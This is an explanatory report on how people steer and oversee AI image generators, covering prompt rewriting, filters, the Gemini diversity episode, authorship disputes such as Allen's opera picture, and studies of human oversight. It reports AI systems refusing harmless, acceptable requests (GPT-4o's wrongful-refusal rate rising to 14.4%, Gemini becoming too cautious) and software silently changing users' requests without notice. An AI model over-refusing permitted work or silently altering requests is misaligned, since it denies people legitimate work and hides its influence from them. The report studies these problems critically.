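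OpenAI still rewrites prompts in its image tool. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, the original request is for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", which doesn't make clear which animal is wearing the scarf. The rewritten prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and friendly, in a "heartwarming style". Someone who wanted the scarf on the cat would probably blame the image model, even though it had followed the rewritten prompt. They might also think the sweetness was the model's default style.

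Rewriting can pull a picture away from what the person wants, as Jahani and colleagues measured in their copying experiment, and their participants didn't know it might happen. What a person can find out depends on the product:

| Product | Can a developer turn rewriting off? | Can a developer read the new prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 on Microsoft's Azure (retired) | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's image tool | The documentation describes no switch | Yes |
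| Google's Imagen 3 and 4 | Yes | Only if the original has fewer than 30 words |

The last row comes from Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*. People who write long prompts may care most about the wording, but under Google's rule they can't check how it was changed. All three makers write their documentation for developers, and someone using an app sees the rewritten prompt only if the app's developer chose to display it.

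Filters can block a prompt before generation or a picture after it, and the chat model can also refuse a request. In tests of GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI's safety report (2025) found that adding chat-model refusals reduced the share of conversations that produced rule-breaking output from 4.5% to 2.9%. It also raised the share of acceptable requests that were wrongly refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. The conversations came from testers trying to defeat the safeguards, so ordinary users should meet fewer refusals.

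When a request is refused, the person at least knows that something stopped it, and Microsoft says its service also gives the category and severity. A request that is changed without notice is harder to detect. Microsoft's rewriting instructions for DALL-E 3 were partly meant to reduce requests for public figures and trademarked characters, so a person could get a lookalike with no sign that the software had intervened. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* says the current safeguards build on those of the previous version, with additions for new risks. A system card describes the product in general, so Ines can't use it to find out whether a filter affected her poster.

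### Gemini's pictures of people

A hidden default can go unnoticed until it produces something absurd, as happened with Google's Gemini app in February 2024. The app had been generating pictures of people for about three weeks when users began sharing plainly inaccurate historical scenes, including racially diverse Nazis, as reported in Android Authority's *Google pauses AI image generation of people after Gemini creates questionable content* (2024). According to Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024), Google admitted on a Wednesday that Gemini was "missing the mark", suspended pictures of people on the Thursday and published a longer explanation on the Friday.

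Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people. Someone who asks for football players, for example, may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. He wrote that the tuning didn't allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, and that the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. He doesn't say whether Google achieved this variety by rewriting prompts, by training or in some other way.

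Google was trying to prevent the kind of sameness that de Groote and Riccio's artists later ran into. Its correction created a new fault, as some of the artists' corrections did. Someone who asked for football players would have had no reason to suspect a deliberate adjustment, since a mixed team looks normal. The same adjustment was obvious in a picture of Nazis because viewers knew the history.

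Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the results were "completely unacceptable", according to an NPR report published by Michigan Public (2024). He promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. His list didn't include showing users what the software had added to their requests.

### Keeping a history

People need a record of their own work to notice patterns in it. Guo, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *PrompTHis*, built a tool that keeps one, with help from two artists who often lost track of what they had tried. A history box lists every prompt in order beside its pictures and highlights the words that changed. A second view, the Image Variant Graph, places similar pictures close together and draws lines between them, each labelled with the words that differ between their prompts. If Ines added "vintage" to several prompts and the lines with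 that label always led to sepia pictures, she could see the word's effect.

Eleven postgraduate students used the system to study three recorded sessions of 15 to 26 steps each. They scored 97% when naming the words that separated two groups of pictures, but 78% when describing what a given word did to the results. Some described the word's most striking effect but missed that it acted differently in other prompts. Nobody did the same tasks without the system, so the scores can't show how much it helped.

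Six other people, four of them art professors, used it to make their own pictures. One, a designer, got stuck with a group of pictures he didn't like, traced them to the phrase "album cover", and got better results after removing it. Looking back over another session, he realised that "light red" had added modern elements to what should have been a traditional Chinese painting. An art professor valued seeing all the pictures from one prompt together, because it showed which prompts gave consistent results. A computer science student said that with only the history box he had concentrated on his latest steps, while the graph reminded him of earlier ones he could combine.

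All six found the history box useful. Only three used the graph to plan their next prompt, and the others thought it more useful for looking back. Some worried that too many pictures and lines would distract them while they worked.

A line in the graph labelled "album cover" may reflect chance unless the seed stays fixed, so a person should look for the same effect several times before trusting it. PrompTHis sent the typed words straight to Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model. If an assistant rewrites the prompts, a history of only what the person typed would make the effects of the assistant's additions look like effects of the person's words. The history would have to store the rewritten prompt too, but Google doesn't provide it for long prompts to Imagen with the rewriter on.

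## Authorship: whether directing and choosing counts as control

A record of prompts and rejected pictures can also help to establish who made the final image. In the United States, the author of a work has the exclusive right to copy and distribute it. If Ines is the author of her poster, she can stop another cycling club from printing it, but if the poster has no author, anyone can copy the fox. Researchers can stop at measuring how much control a person had, but copyright officials and judges have to decide whether it was enough to make that person the author.

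American courts have settled only the case in which a person claims no creative contribution. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture as the work of a program he called the Creativity Machine. In Thaler v. Perlmutter, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that copyright law requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). The appeals court didn't decide how much a person has to contribute when using AI as a tool. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025), an article for lawyers, predicts that Jason Allen's case will address that question.

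### Jason Allen's opera picture

In 2022, Allen used Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won an art prize at Colorado's state fair. It shows women in Victorian dress performing opera on a stage, with an audience and a window onto the world outside. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. From each set of four pictures, he could pick one and ask for four more with a similar style and composition. He eventually accepted one picture, enlarged it, corrected flaws in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another program.

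Allen applied to register the picture that September without mentioning AI. The U.S. Copyright Office learned from the press coverage that he had used Midjourney. It offered to register his own changes if he stated that he wasn't claiming the Midjourney picture underneath them. Allen wanted to register the whole picture, so the Office refused, and in September 2024 he sued. Both sides agree that a person can be the author of what they do in Photoshop, but they disagree about whether Allen is the author of the picture Midjourney produced.

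### The Copyright Office's argument

The Office set out its general position in its January 2025 report and applied it to Allen a year later in a court brief, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). In outline, it argues:

1. The author of a picture is the person who turns an idea into expression, the particular shapes, colours and arrangement that a viewer sees.
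2. A prompt conveys ideas.
3. The model supplies the expression.
4. Revising the prompt and trying again doesn't change this, however often a person does it.
5. Someone who only writes prompts is therefore not the author of the resulting picture.

The first premise comes from copyright law's distinction between an idea and its expression. Anyone may paint a fox on a bicycle, but they may not copy Ines's fox. An author doesn't have to do the physical work, though. In one case that the Office cites, a man assembled a series of maps and told a printer in detail how to combine them. The court held that he could be the author because the printer only had to carry out his instructions. In another, a builder gave a contractor a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. He was not an author, because the contractor had worked out the drawings. On this view, a person can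 direct someone else's work and still be the author, as long as the other person doesn't make the expressive decisions.

The Office supports the second and third premises with pictures made by Midjourney. The prompt "white bunny with low ears, rainbow background, love, cute, happy" produced four rabbits that differ in pose, angle, lighting and distance. Several have upright ears, one is missing an ear, and at least one looks unhappy. "Celadon owl pitcher" produced 12 green owl jugs with different shapes, shades and eyes. A longer prompt described an elderly woman called Raya, a hologram aboard a Star Trek spaceship. The woman in the resulting picture wasn't elderly, the setting was generic science fiction, and Midjourney added a viewing screen that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Midjourney told users in its instructions that it would randomise anything they left out.

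These examples show that a prompt alone doesn't determine a picture. They are weaker evidence about Allen's case, because the Office had to use other people's prompts. Allen wouldn't disclose his own, which he thought would be like explaining a magic trick. A three-word prompt about a jug leaves much more open than a detailed paragraph would. But Allen didn't claim to have specified how many people appear, the colours of particular dresses or where the light comes from. Even a very long prompt would probably have left most such details to Midjourney.

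The fourth premise matters most to Allen. The Office says in its 2025 report that however often a person revises a prompt, "the final output reflects the user's acceptance of the AI system's interpretation" (quoted in The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*). It compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, rejects several attempts and then accepts one. The collector may have worked hard at giving directions, but the Supreme Court ruled in Feist, a 1991 case about telephone directories, that effort doesn't create copyright. The copying experiments lend the Office some support, since GPT-4o's blind rewording achieved about half the improvement that people made over repeated attempts.

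But the Office understates how much each round affected the next. In a footnote, it says that nothing in the record suggests that the first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the 624th, and that at each stage Allen could only accept a whole picture or reject it and try again. Allen's earlier prompts may have had no effect on later pictures, but the Office's own description of the variations feature says that the picture he chose influenced the style and composition of the next four.

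In the same footnote, the U.S. Copyright Office says the case doesn't concern newer models, released from early 2025, that can edit a picture in response to ordinary language. If Ines asks such a model for amber lamps and gets them with everything else unchanged, she has determined the colour of the lamps in a way that Allen couldn't have with a fresh prompt. The Office also based its conclusion about prompts on the technology generally available when it wrote the report. The third premise is therefore a factual claim about particular models, which could be true of Midjourney in 2022 and partly false of a current editor.

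### Allen's reply

Allen argues that copyright law requires very little creativity from an author. In Feist, the Supreme Court said that "even a slight amount" is enough. Allen had a picture in mind, chose its subject, colours, style and period, then compared hundreds of results with what he wanted. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports his argument that this easily meets the standard. The Copyright Office replies that it never found the picture uncreative and disputes only how much of its creativity is Allen's.

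Allen's best argument is the comparison with photography. In 1884, the Supreme Court held that the photographer Napoleon Sarony was the author of a portrait of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had formed the image. Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and evoked the expression on Wilde's face. Allen says he made similar decisions in words. He adds that the Copyright Act doesn't restrict the tools an author may use, and that courts have never refused a photographer copyright for having too little control over the result.

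In *Prompting Progress*, the legal scholar Edward Lee argues that neither the Constitution nor the Copyright Act requires authors to control or predict the final work, or to keep chance out of it. He made a similar argument to the court in a brief supporting Allen.

The comparison with photography is hardest for the Copyright Office to answer when the photograph is ordinary. When a tourist points a phone at a street and taps the screen, the phone sets the focus and exposure, and the tourist has not arranged the buildings or the people. Yet Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1921 that no photograph, however simple, can be "unaffected by the personal influence of the author", quoted in *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If pointing and tapping is enough for authorship, it seems odd that making hundreds of decisions about the scene, costume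 and colour of a generated image is not.

The Office answers that a photographer's decisions fix particular features of the picture. If Sarony had turned Wilde's head to the left, the portrait would show it turned to the left. Even the tourist who steps two metres to the right determines how the angle of every building changes. When Allen asked for a stage, however, Midjourney determined where it went and what it looked like.

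This difference is real, but it is one of degree. If Allen had asked for a circus instead of an opera, he would probably have got a circus, so he controlled the subject in the sense that a different decision would have changed it. He had much less control over the position of each singer. Sarony didn't control everything either, since Wilde supplied the face. Allen's motion cites a law review article's claim that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. The Office says this is irrelevant because the Supreme Court didn't consider it. That is a fair answer about what the 1884 ruling means, but if the claim is true, Sarony had less direct control than the Office's comparison suggests.

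Both sides in *Allen v. Perlmutter* have finished their written arguments. The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling by the end of September 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Law360's case page lists William J. Martinez as the judge.

When the judge rules, he may not say how much control is enough. Allen is challenging an agency's decision, so the judge has to consider whether the Office acted reasonably and lawfully. He could uphold the refusal because Allen wouldn't disclaim the Midjourney material, although he would probably still have to accept that Allen didn't author that material. If Allen wins, the judge could simply tell the Office to reconsider the application with more attention to the facts.

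### Accidents in photography

Photographs often include something the photographer didn't plan. Suppose Ines photographs a cyclist under a street lamp, and a fox runs into view as she presses the shutter. Few people would say that the fox makes the photograph any less her work. Suppose instead that she types "a cyclist under a street lamp" and the generator adds a fox. Allen's argument implies that the fox shouldn't make this image any less her work either.

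The fox's chance appearance shouldn't count against her. The main problem with her claim is that little of the generated picture is hers beyond the idea in the prompt. The viewpoint, the lamp and the cyclist's coat all came from the model and the noise, as did the fox. In the photograph, the fox's position in the frame depends partly on where she stood and when she pressed the shutter, and her framing and timing would still be there without the fox. The Office makes much the same point when it says that randomness doesn't bar registration and only indicates how much of the expression came from Midjourney.

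Allen also relies on a 1951 case about engravings copied from old paintings. The judges suggested that if a clap of thunder made an engraver's hand slip, the engraver could adopt the accidental change and own the copyright in it. The Office replies that this was a side remark, and that the slip would still be the engraver's own work. The second reply isn't fully convincing, because a slip caused by a loud noise expresses nothing, so the engraver's creative act seems to lie in looking at the result and deciding to keep it. If that decision counts toward the engraver's authorship, it should count toward Allen's too, although the engraver also made the rest of the plate.

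A closer comparison would be a camera on Ines's handlebars that takes a picture every few seconds during a ride. From 2,000 pictures she chooses the best, which happens to show a fox. She chose the route and the camera's angle, but she didn't compose that picture or decide when to take it. Her claim to it would rest largely on selection, as Allen's does. The cases he and the Office cite don't settle whether selection is enough. In Harney v. Sony, one of the cases Allen uses for his argument about luck, the judges said they weren't dealing with an unusual moment that a photographer had happened to catch.

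Harney suggests a possible compromise. The case concerned a photograph of a father carrying his daughter on his shoulders, with a church behind them. The court held that the photographer's copyright in the picture didn't cover the pose, the clothes, the things they carried or the church against a blue sky. By analogy, a person who writes prompts might have a narrow copyright that covers only what came from their decisions.

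Allen would still have to say what that includes. Nobody can own the idea of opera singers in Victorian dress, so he would need to point to more specific features and show that they followed from his choices. His prompts and rejected pictures might have helped, but he kept the prompts secret.

### Choosing one picture from thousands

If Midjourney returned four pictures each time, Allen's 624 prompts produced 2,496 pictures. Choosing one picture from that many conveys only about as much information as 11 yes-or-no answers, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. Suppose Ines cares about whether the fox faces left, whether the street is wet and other features that each appear in half of the pictures, independently of one another. If she wants 11 such features, she can expect about one of the 2,496 pictures to have them all. If she wants 20, she will probably have to give some up. A crowded opera scene contains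 far more than 20 details that could have been different.

The calculation changes if each choice affects the next set of pictures. Choosing one of four pictures can convey as much as two yes-or-no answers, so 624 choices could convey as much as 1,248 answers. Allen would have reached this upper limit only if he had built on his previous choice every time and Midjourney had kept what he liked, and the record doesn't show how often he built on a previous choice. But a series of choices can steer the result. In the experiment by Vafa and colleagues, people who picked from suggested variations got closer to their goals than people who rewrote their prompts.

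Allen concedes that choosing a shell on a beach may not make someone its owner. Picking a favourite from 2,496 unrelated pictures is much like choosing that shell. Someone who chooses a picture, gets four variations on it and chooses again is more like a breeder, who never designs an animal but whose decisions shape later generations. The Office would object that a breeder isn't an author either. It cites a ruling that a wildflower garden couldn't have copyright because it owed its form to nature. A person can therefore have considerable control over a picture without legally being its author.

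Selection also gives a person all of a picture or none of it. If Ines likes the fox in the third picture and the street in the seventh, she can't get both by choosing a picture. The illustrator with the lighthouse controlled whether her book cover had a gull, but only if she had an equally good picture without one.

It also matters whether the person had a goal before seeing the pictures. Allen's lawyer told the Office that Allen had accepted the first picture because he was "aesthetically attracted to it" and because it resembled what he intended. If he wanted singers on a stage and searched until he found them, he was steering towards a goal, but if he liked a picture when it appeared, he may have discovered the goal at that moment, as Ines did with the heron. Copyright law doesn't require an author to plan everything in advance, so this doesn't decide the case, but it does affect how much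 his 624 prompts count as evidence of control.

### What people had to show

The Office had registered hundreds of works that include AI pictures by January 2025, and thousands a year later, by its own count. Applicants have to disclose the AI material and briefly explain what they contributed, according to Bilzin Sumberg's *Authorship Requirement of AI Copyright* (2026). They don't have to list every tool or calculate how much of the work each one produced.

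One example is "Zarya of the Dawn", a comic book by Kristina Kashtanova, who made the pictures in Midjourney with what they described as "hundreds or thousands" of prompts. The US Copyright Office decided that Kashtanova wasn't the author of the individual pictures, but it registered the text and the way Kashtanova had selected the pictures and arranged them with the text. The Office also accepted that edits to individual pictures could count as authorship, but it would need to compare the pictures before and after editing to judge this.

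The registration of "A Single Piece of American Cheese" extended this approach to one picture. Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, generated a starting picture and then used inpainting about 35 times to add or replace parts of it. The Office first refused to register it, but did so in January 2025 after he explained the process and supplied a time-lapse recording. The registration covers his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI material. Because he didn't draw the parts himself, other people may be free to copy individual ones.

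Keirsey used far fewer steps than Allen, but he could decide where each new element went and keep the parts he had already approved. The recording also let an examiner see him make those decisions. Allen's total of 624 prompts measures his effort but doesn't connect any decision to a particular part of his picture.

A newer lawsuit, Suryast v. Perlmutter, concerns an image Ankit Sahni made from his own photograph. He photographed a sunset over a building and had a program redraw it in the style of Van Gogh's "Starry Night". The Office refused to register the result, and he sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates considers his facts potentially stronger than Allen's, partly because it isn't clear what he could disclaim. He can show his photograph beside the result to prove which shapes came from it. But the Office could ask him to disclaim the painted surface, because "in the style of Van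 Gogh" is an idea and the program determined how each part of the sky was painted.

In Li v. Liu, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in November 2023 that a man who had used Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman was its author and held the copyright. He had chosen the prompts and settings and adjusted them after seeing early results, and the court treated these choices as his own aesthetic judgment. He could set out his prompts, settings and seed, and show that changing them changed the picture. This is good evidence that his decisions affected the picture, but it doesn't show that he could predict how.

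Later Chinese rulings show that prompting an image generator doesn't always make someone the author. A court in Zhangjiagang rejected a designer's claim to Midjourney pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because she couldn't reproduce them or provide original records of how she had developed them. The Beijing Internet Court refused another claim, in a case it publicised in 2025, because the claimant offered only a reconstruction made afterwards. A reconstruction can show that a method works, but not that the claimant made those creative choices at the time.

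Someone who may need to prove authorship should save the prompts, settings, seeds and intermediate pictures while working. With many current products this record would be incomplete, because the assistant rewrites the prompt or the software doesn't reveal the seed.

### How creators divide the credit

People who make pictures can form their own view of who did what without a court ruling. In *Who Shaped What?*, Sahni, Dierk and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to edit images with Roop, a system that records how each part of a picture developed. The user uploads an image and describes a mood, such as "lively and festive" for a beach photograph. A language model then suggests changes to the sky, the water and other regions. The user can preview, accept, reject or discuss each suggestion in a chat. They can also ignore the suggestions, paint over an area with a brush and write their own request.

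Participants tried both ways of working. They marked what they and the AI had contributed before looking at Roop's record. They generally credited themselves with directing the changes and the AI with determining the visual details. This is close to the Office's division between ideas and expression, though participants were judging their creative contribution, not legal authorship. It also fits the reason P6, the Chinese painter, gave for reserving faces for herself.

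Fourteen of the 20 participants rated their own contribution lower when the AI suggested what to edit. The Office's argument doesn't explain this drop, because the same model draws the pixels in both cases and the law doesn't protect the idea of adding boats to the water. The drop suggests that it matters to the person editing who thought of the boats. The sample is small, though. If the other six had all rated their contribution higher with suggestions, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

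Participants also judged their contribution partly by whether the edits achieved what they intended. They were stricter than Allen, who counts failed prompts as part of his creative work. People can also feel that they directed a picture without wanting to claim it as their own. Users of Proactive Co-Creator, for example, rated their agency higher than their authorship.

Roop's record is a heat map over the finished picture. Warm colours mark the regions with the most recorded back-and-forth between the person and the AI, and pointing at a region brings up its history. The map reminded participants of things they had forgotten, but often didn't change whom they credited. The same sequence of rejections and revisions could mean that a person was forcing the AI towards an idea they already had, or that they were exploring one the AI had suggested.

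Sahni and colleagues present the map as a way to start a conversation, not as a measure of contribution, and the scoring justifies that caution. Any edit that a person starts with the brush automatically gets the highest score. Yet some of those edits grew out of earlier AI suggestions, so a region could appear red, marking it as the person's own initiative, when the idea came from the AI. To tell the difference, an examiner would need to know what the person wanted before the first suggestion appeared, which a log that starts with the first click doesn't record.

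## What image work shows about human oversight of AI

To oversee the program that makes her poster, Ines only has to be able to spot a bad poster and stop it from being used, whether or not she is the poster's legal author. Researchers who study oversight usually think about higher-stakes uses, such as software that ranks university applicants, but people who make pictures do a small version of the same job many times an hour.

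### Four conditions for effective oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, try to define "effective". They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this if and only if they have:

- causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects
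- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to see what could go wrong and what would prevent it
- self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, the wish to do the job properly

An overseer with a broken stop button has no causal power, and one whose mind wanders from the boredom of watching a fleet of driverless cars has lost self-control. A racist who overrules an admissions program whenever it ranks people of colour highly may be powerful, well informed and alert, but has the wrong intentions. Causal power, knowledge, self-control and the right intentions all come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job.

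An ordinary poster generator isn't a high-risk system, so applying these conditions to pictures extends them beyond the paper. Ines has plenty of causal power to reject pictures, since she can delete any of them before anyone else sees it, but she has much less power to get the picture she wants. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system. The "locked" setting in reComposer is nearly one, because the image model's output may not follow it.

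Weak controls may also make people less attentive. In a study involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than participants who had one. A machine-learning engineer who tried reComposer made a similar comment about image generation, saying they had perhaps fallen into letting the model decide because they had no control anyway.

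People have good epistemic access to faults in plain view, but poor access to slow drift, patterns across many pictures and rewritten prompts. Even a visible fault can go uncorrected for a whole session. A marketing manager in the study by Li and colleagues said at the start that they wanted a clay style to match their company's other graphics. The manager forgot to put this in the prompt, and the chat tool produced an animated style. They kept editing without correcting the style, and were surprised when the researchers pointed it out.

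The manager wanted clay, could see that the style was wrong and could have changed it. Li and colleagues blame anchoring, but the manager had left clay out before seeing any picture, so forgetfulness may be enough to explain the mistake. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the mistake could be a lapse of attention, which falls under self-control, or a failure of epistemic access, because an anchor makes people notice whatever agrees with it.

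Intentions are harder to assess. Ines wants a good poster, but she also wants to finish it, and the designers in the cereal project passed work they considered merely adequate. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a hiring manager who has to pick the best candidates and also check the software for unfairness. A person's intentions can also be bad. Someone faking a photograph of a politician may steer the generator skillfully, and better steering would make the fake more convincing. A person can therefore control a system closely without reducing risk, as oversight is meant to do.

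### Agreeing on the goal, the process and the result

Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, describe three kinds of alignment based on what a user needs. In specification alignment, the person and the AI agree on what the AI should produce. In process alignment, the person gets some control over how the AI produces it. In evaluation alignment, the person gets help checking and understanding the result. For example, a coding assistant asked for a to-do list app might first list the planned features, then say which code libraries it will use, and finally run the app in a safe environment so the person can try it.

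In Midjourney, people specify what they want in a prompt and can refine it by asking for variations on a picture. The "describe" command turns an uploaded picture into four prompts, from which people can learn what wording to use. The "chaos" setting gives them some control over the process by making the pictures more varied, but they can't preview its effect. PromptPaint, a research system, gives more control by letting people switch to another prompt while the picture is still forming. Terry and colleagues see less need for help with evaluation because people can review pictures quickly, but they suggest showing which words produced which parts of the picture.

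Ines does all three kinds of aligning. She works on the specification when she answers a question about the viewpoint, on the process when she sets how much noise to mix into her collage, and on evaluation when she subtracts the new poster from the master copy to look for changes. Choosing one picture out of four is both evaluation and specification if the software bases the next four on her choice.

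These distinctions help locate a failure. The marketing manager left clay out of the specification and then didn't check the result against their own plan, so more control over the process wouldn't have helped. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) uses the same framework to argue that tests of a model's answers miss such failures. A model can answer correctly and still fail users who have no way to verify the answer. *SPEAR* (2026) extends the framework to AI agents, which plan and act on a person's behalf.

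People and software can reach agreement before, during or after the work. Terry and colleagues think it can be efficient for the AI to act first when fixing the result is no harder than fixing the request. They recommend checking its interpretation of the request beforehand if its actions are costly, affect safety or can't be undone.

### When nobody intervenes

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, removed the person from the loop. They had Stable Diffusion XL make a picture from a prompt, had another model, LLaVA, describe the picture in 50 words or fewer, and used the description as the next prompt. They tried 100 deliberately varied starting prompts, each at seven levels of randomness in the captions, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

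One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents while trying to win support for a fragile peace deal. The pictures first showed what might be a politician with a newspaper, then people reading in a library, then the library's architecture, and finally a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. The researchers sorted the 700 final descriptions into 12 groups and called the results "visual elevator music".

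More randomness in the captions made the pictures change more from round to round, but it didn't prevent the convergence. The pictures also converged when the researchers paired four image generators with four captioning models. The choice of captioning model explained about 14% of the variation in how far each round moved, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%. In this loop, the drift seems to depend more on how one model describes a picture than on how another draws it.

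Hintze and colleagues overstate the convergence when they call the results nearly identical. Their sorting method always produces groups, and some are broad, such as natural landscapes and animals. They also describe the systems as judging their own work, but neither model judged anything. The captioning model received only the latest picture, and nothing in the loop compared that picture with the original prompt. If the picture showed only a man with a newspaper, the captioning model had no information about the peace deal in the prompt.

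Hintze and colleagues point out that people who retell a story from memory, one after another, also drift towards what they expect to hear. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a goal disappears when nothing in the loop keeps track of it. The researchers recommend continued human involvement, but they didn't test a loop that included a person, so they can't say how much a person would help or how often that person would need to check.

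Other loops behave similarly. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), successive pictures became much alike from about the second round. This shows that a run settles quickly, though different runs may settle in different places. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) ran such loops on newer systems, including GPT-4o, and reports that they favour strongly associated concepts over what a picture shows. *SCHEMA for Gemini 3 Pro Image* (2026) says that model's pictures get steadily worse when people feed them back in as references. The claim rests on a few practitioners' observations, but it fits the drift that others have measured over repeated edits.

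### Where people still step in

Developers can have an image agent check its pictures against a goal and revise them in a loop. In *Generation Navigator* (2026), a reviewer model scores each picture for its looks and its match to the request, and a navigator model decides whether to revise it or stop. *An LLM-LVLM Driven Agent for Iterative and Fine-Grained Image Editing* (2025) tested how much such checking helps. Its editing agent averaged 3.67, but 3.22 without the model that evaluates each result and 3.12 without repeated feedback. Twenty people also rated the finished edits, but they couldn't intervene while the agent worked.

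An agent that checks a picture against the written request can still miss what the person wanted. Such an agent could have approved the marketing manager's animated graphic, because the prompt didn't mention clay. *PhotoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that edits photographs autonomously but also has a mode in which the user guides the edits.

There seems to be no published study of people supervising an agent that generates, inspects and revises whole pictures by itself. *PaintCopilot* (2026), which comes fairly close, describes a painting program that predicts the finished picture from the canvas so far. The artist can let the program paint, and it then adds strokes one at a time, adjusting each towards its prediction, until the artist takes over again. Ten people, three of them professional artists, used it for two weeks and made at least three paintings each.

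Seven of the artists tried letting the program paint, and four of those said the number of strokes they allowed before taking over varied. They often stepped in because of what they saw on the canvas. One stopped the program when it covered facial details they had already drawn, and another when it turned a sketch into large, blurred patches of colour. A third was painting a landscape, which the program misclassified as a portrait, the only kind of painting in its training data. This artist kept adding landscape details until the classification changed. Others undid strokes or painted over them.

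Participants rated their control at 4.4 out of 7 on average and the program's fit with their intended direction at 3.8, but they differed widely. Five would probably or definitely keep using it, and three probably or definitely wouldn't. Several liked its suggestions while they were still exploring, but it hindered them once they wanted exact shapes. One artist said the amount of help it gave didn't always match what they wanted at that moment.

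reComposer let people intervene before the model generated a picture. Six of the eight professionals used its planning agent to review and correct the model's assumptions. An account manager made sure the people in a training picture would match the company's workforce. A visual designer saw that the model had assumed a three-dimensional, isometric drawing and realised they preferred a flat one. The professionals didn't want to decide everything, though. The machine-learning engineer gladly left the colours to the model.

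None of the eight used image generators for finished work in their jobs. The visual designer said these tools "get to 90% really quickly" but that the last 10% was very difficult. People seem to want a similar division of labour with AI agents in general. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), they are willing to let agents carry out tasks but want to approve important steps, keep authority over consequential decisions and continue doing the parts they value. The Chinese painter who let AI draw backgrounds but never faces divided the work in much the same way.

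### From pictures to other outputs

Image work might also indicate how well people can control AI systems that write reports, change software or send messages. The argument would go like this:

1. People can judge a picture quickly.
2. Rejecting a picture costs little.
3. People still often fail to get the picture they want.
4. So people will find it harder to control AI whose outputs are long, hidden or irreversible.

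Terry and colleagues claim that people can judge pictures quickly, whereas code and mathematical proofs can be very hard to verify. Vafa and colleagues provide much of the evidence that people fail to produce the images they aim for. The inference from these findings to other outputs is this report's own.

People can judge most of what a picture shows at a glance, but the marketing manager missed a wrong style for a whole session. This weakens the argument, which relies on pictures being easy to check. If people fail partly because pictures are harder to check than they look, we can infer less from their failures about outputs that are even harder to check.

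Rejecting a picture costs a few cents and usually harms nobody. But low stakes may make people careless. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, who said they check its work less when little depends on it. People might therefore oversee AI better when it writes an important report than when it makes a poster.

The failures are well documented, but mostly for older models and for people who could use only text. People had similar trouble steering language models towards a particular headline, so the failures aren't unique to images.

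The conclusion also assumes that other outputs, which are harder to check, aren't enough easier to control to make up for it. Text is easier to control in at least one way. A person can correct a wrong sentence without changing any others, while an AI image editor asked to fix the lamps may also redraw the fox.

Long text is still hard to check, because someone has to find the wrong sentence. Suppose an AI writes a report with 200 factual claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The chance that all of them are right is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Checking them at 30 seconds each takes an hour and 40 minutes. A person can delete a bad poster and look at the next in seconds, but doing the same with reports would be a poor strategy. It would take between seven and eight drafts on average to get one without an error, and someone would have to check each draft.

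Dissanayake and colleagues studied hidden faults directly. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the researchers planted a "silent defect", which broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did much better when a check failed and a comment explained why.

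Experience helped participants fix silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A recent failure may have helped too. Participants fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The study supports the claim that people miss hidden faults in an agent's work, but it can't show that code is harder to control than pictures because participants didn't make any pictures.

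People who make pictures rely mostly on trying repeatedly and discarding the failures, which doesn't work when an action can't be undone. Ines can make five bad posters before a good one, but she can't send the club's members five bad emails first. She has to check the agent's plan instead, as Terry and colleagues recommend. The reComposer study suggests that people use a plan to correct assumptions, but they may check it less carefully when the agent is fast. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out that oversight tools are generally designed for users who have the time and motivation to inspect the work, whereas people often have only short, unpredictable gaps while they wait for an agent.

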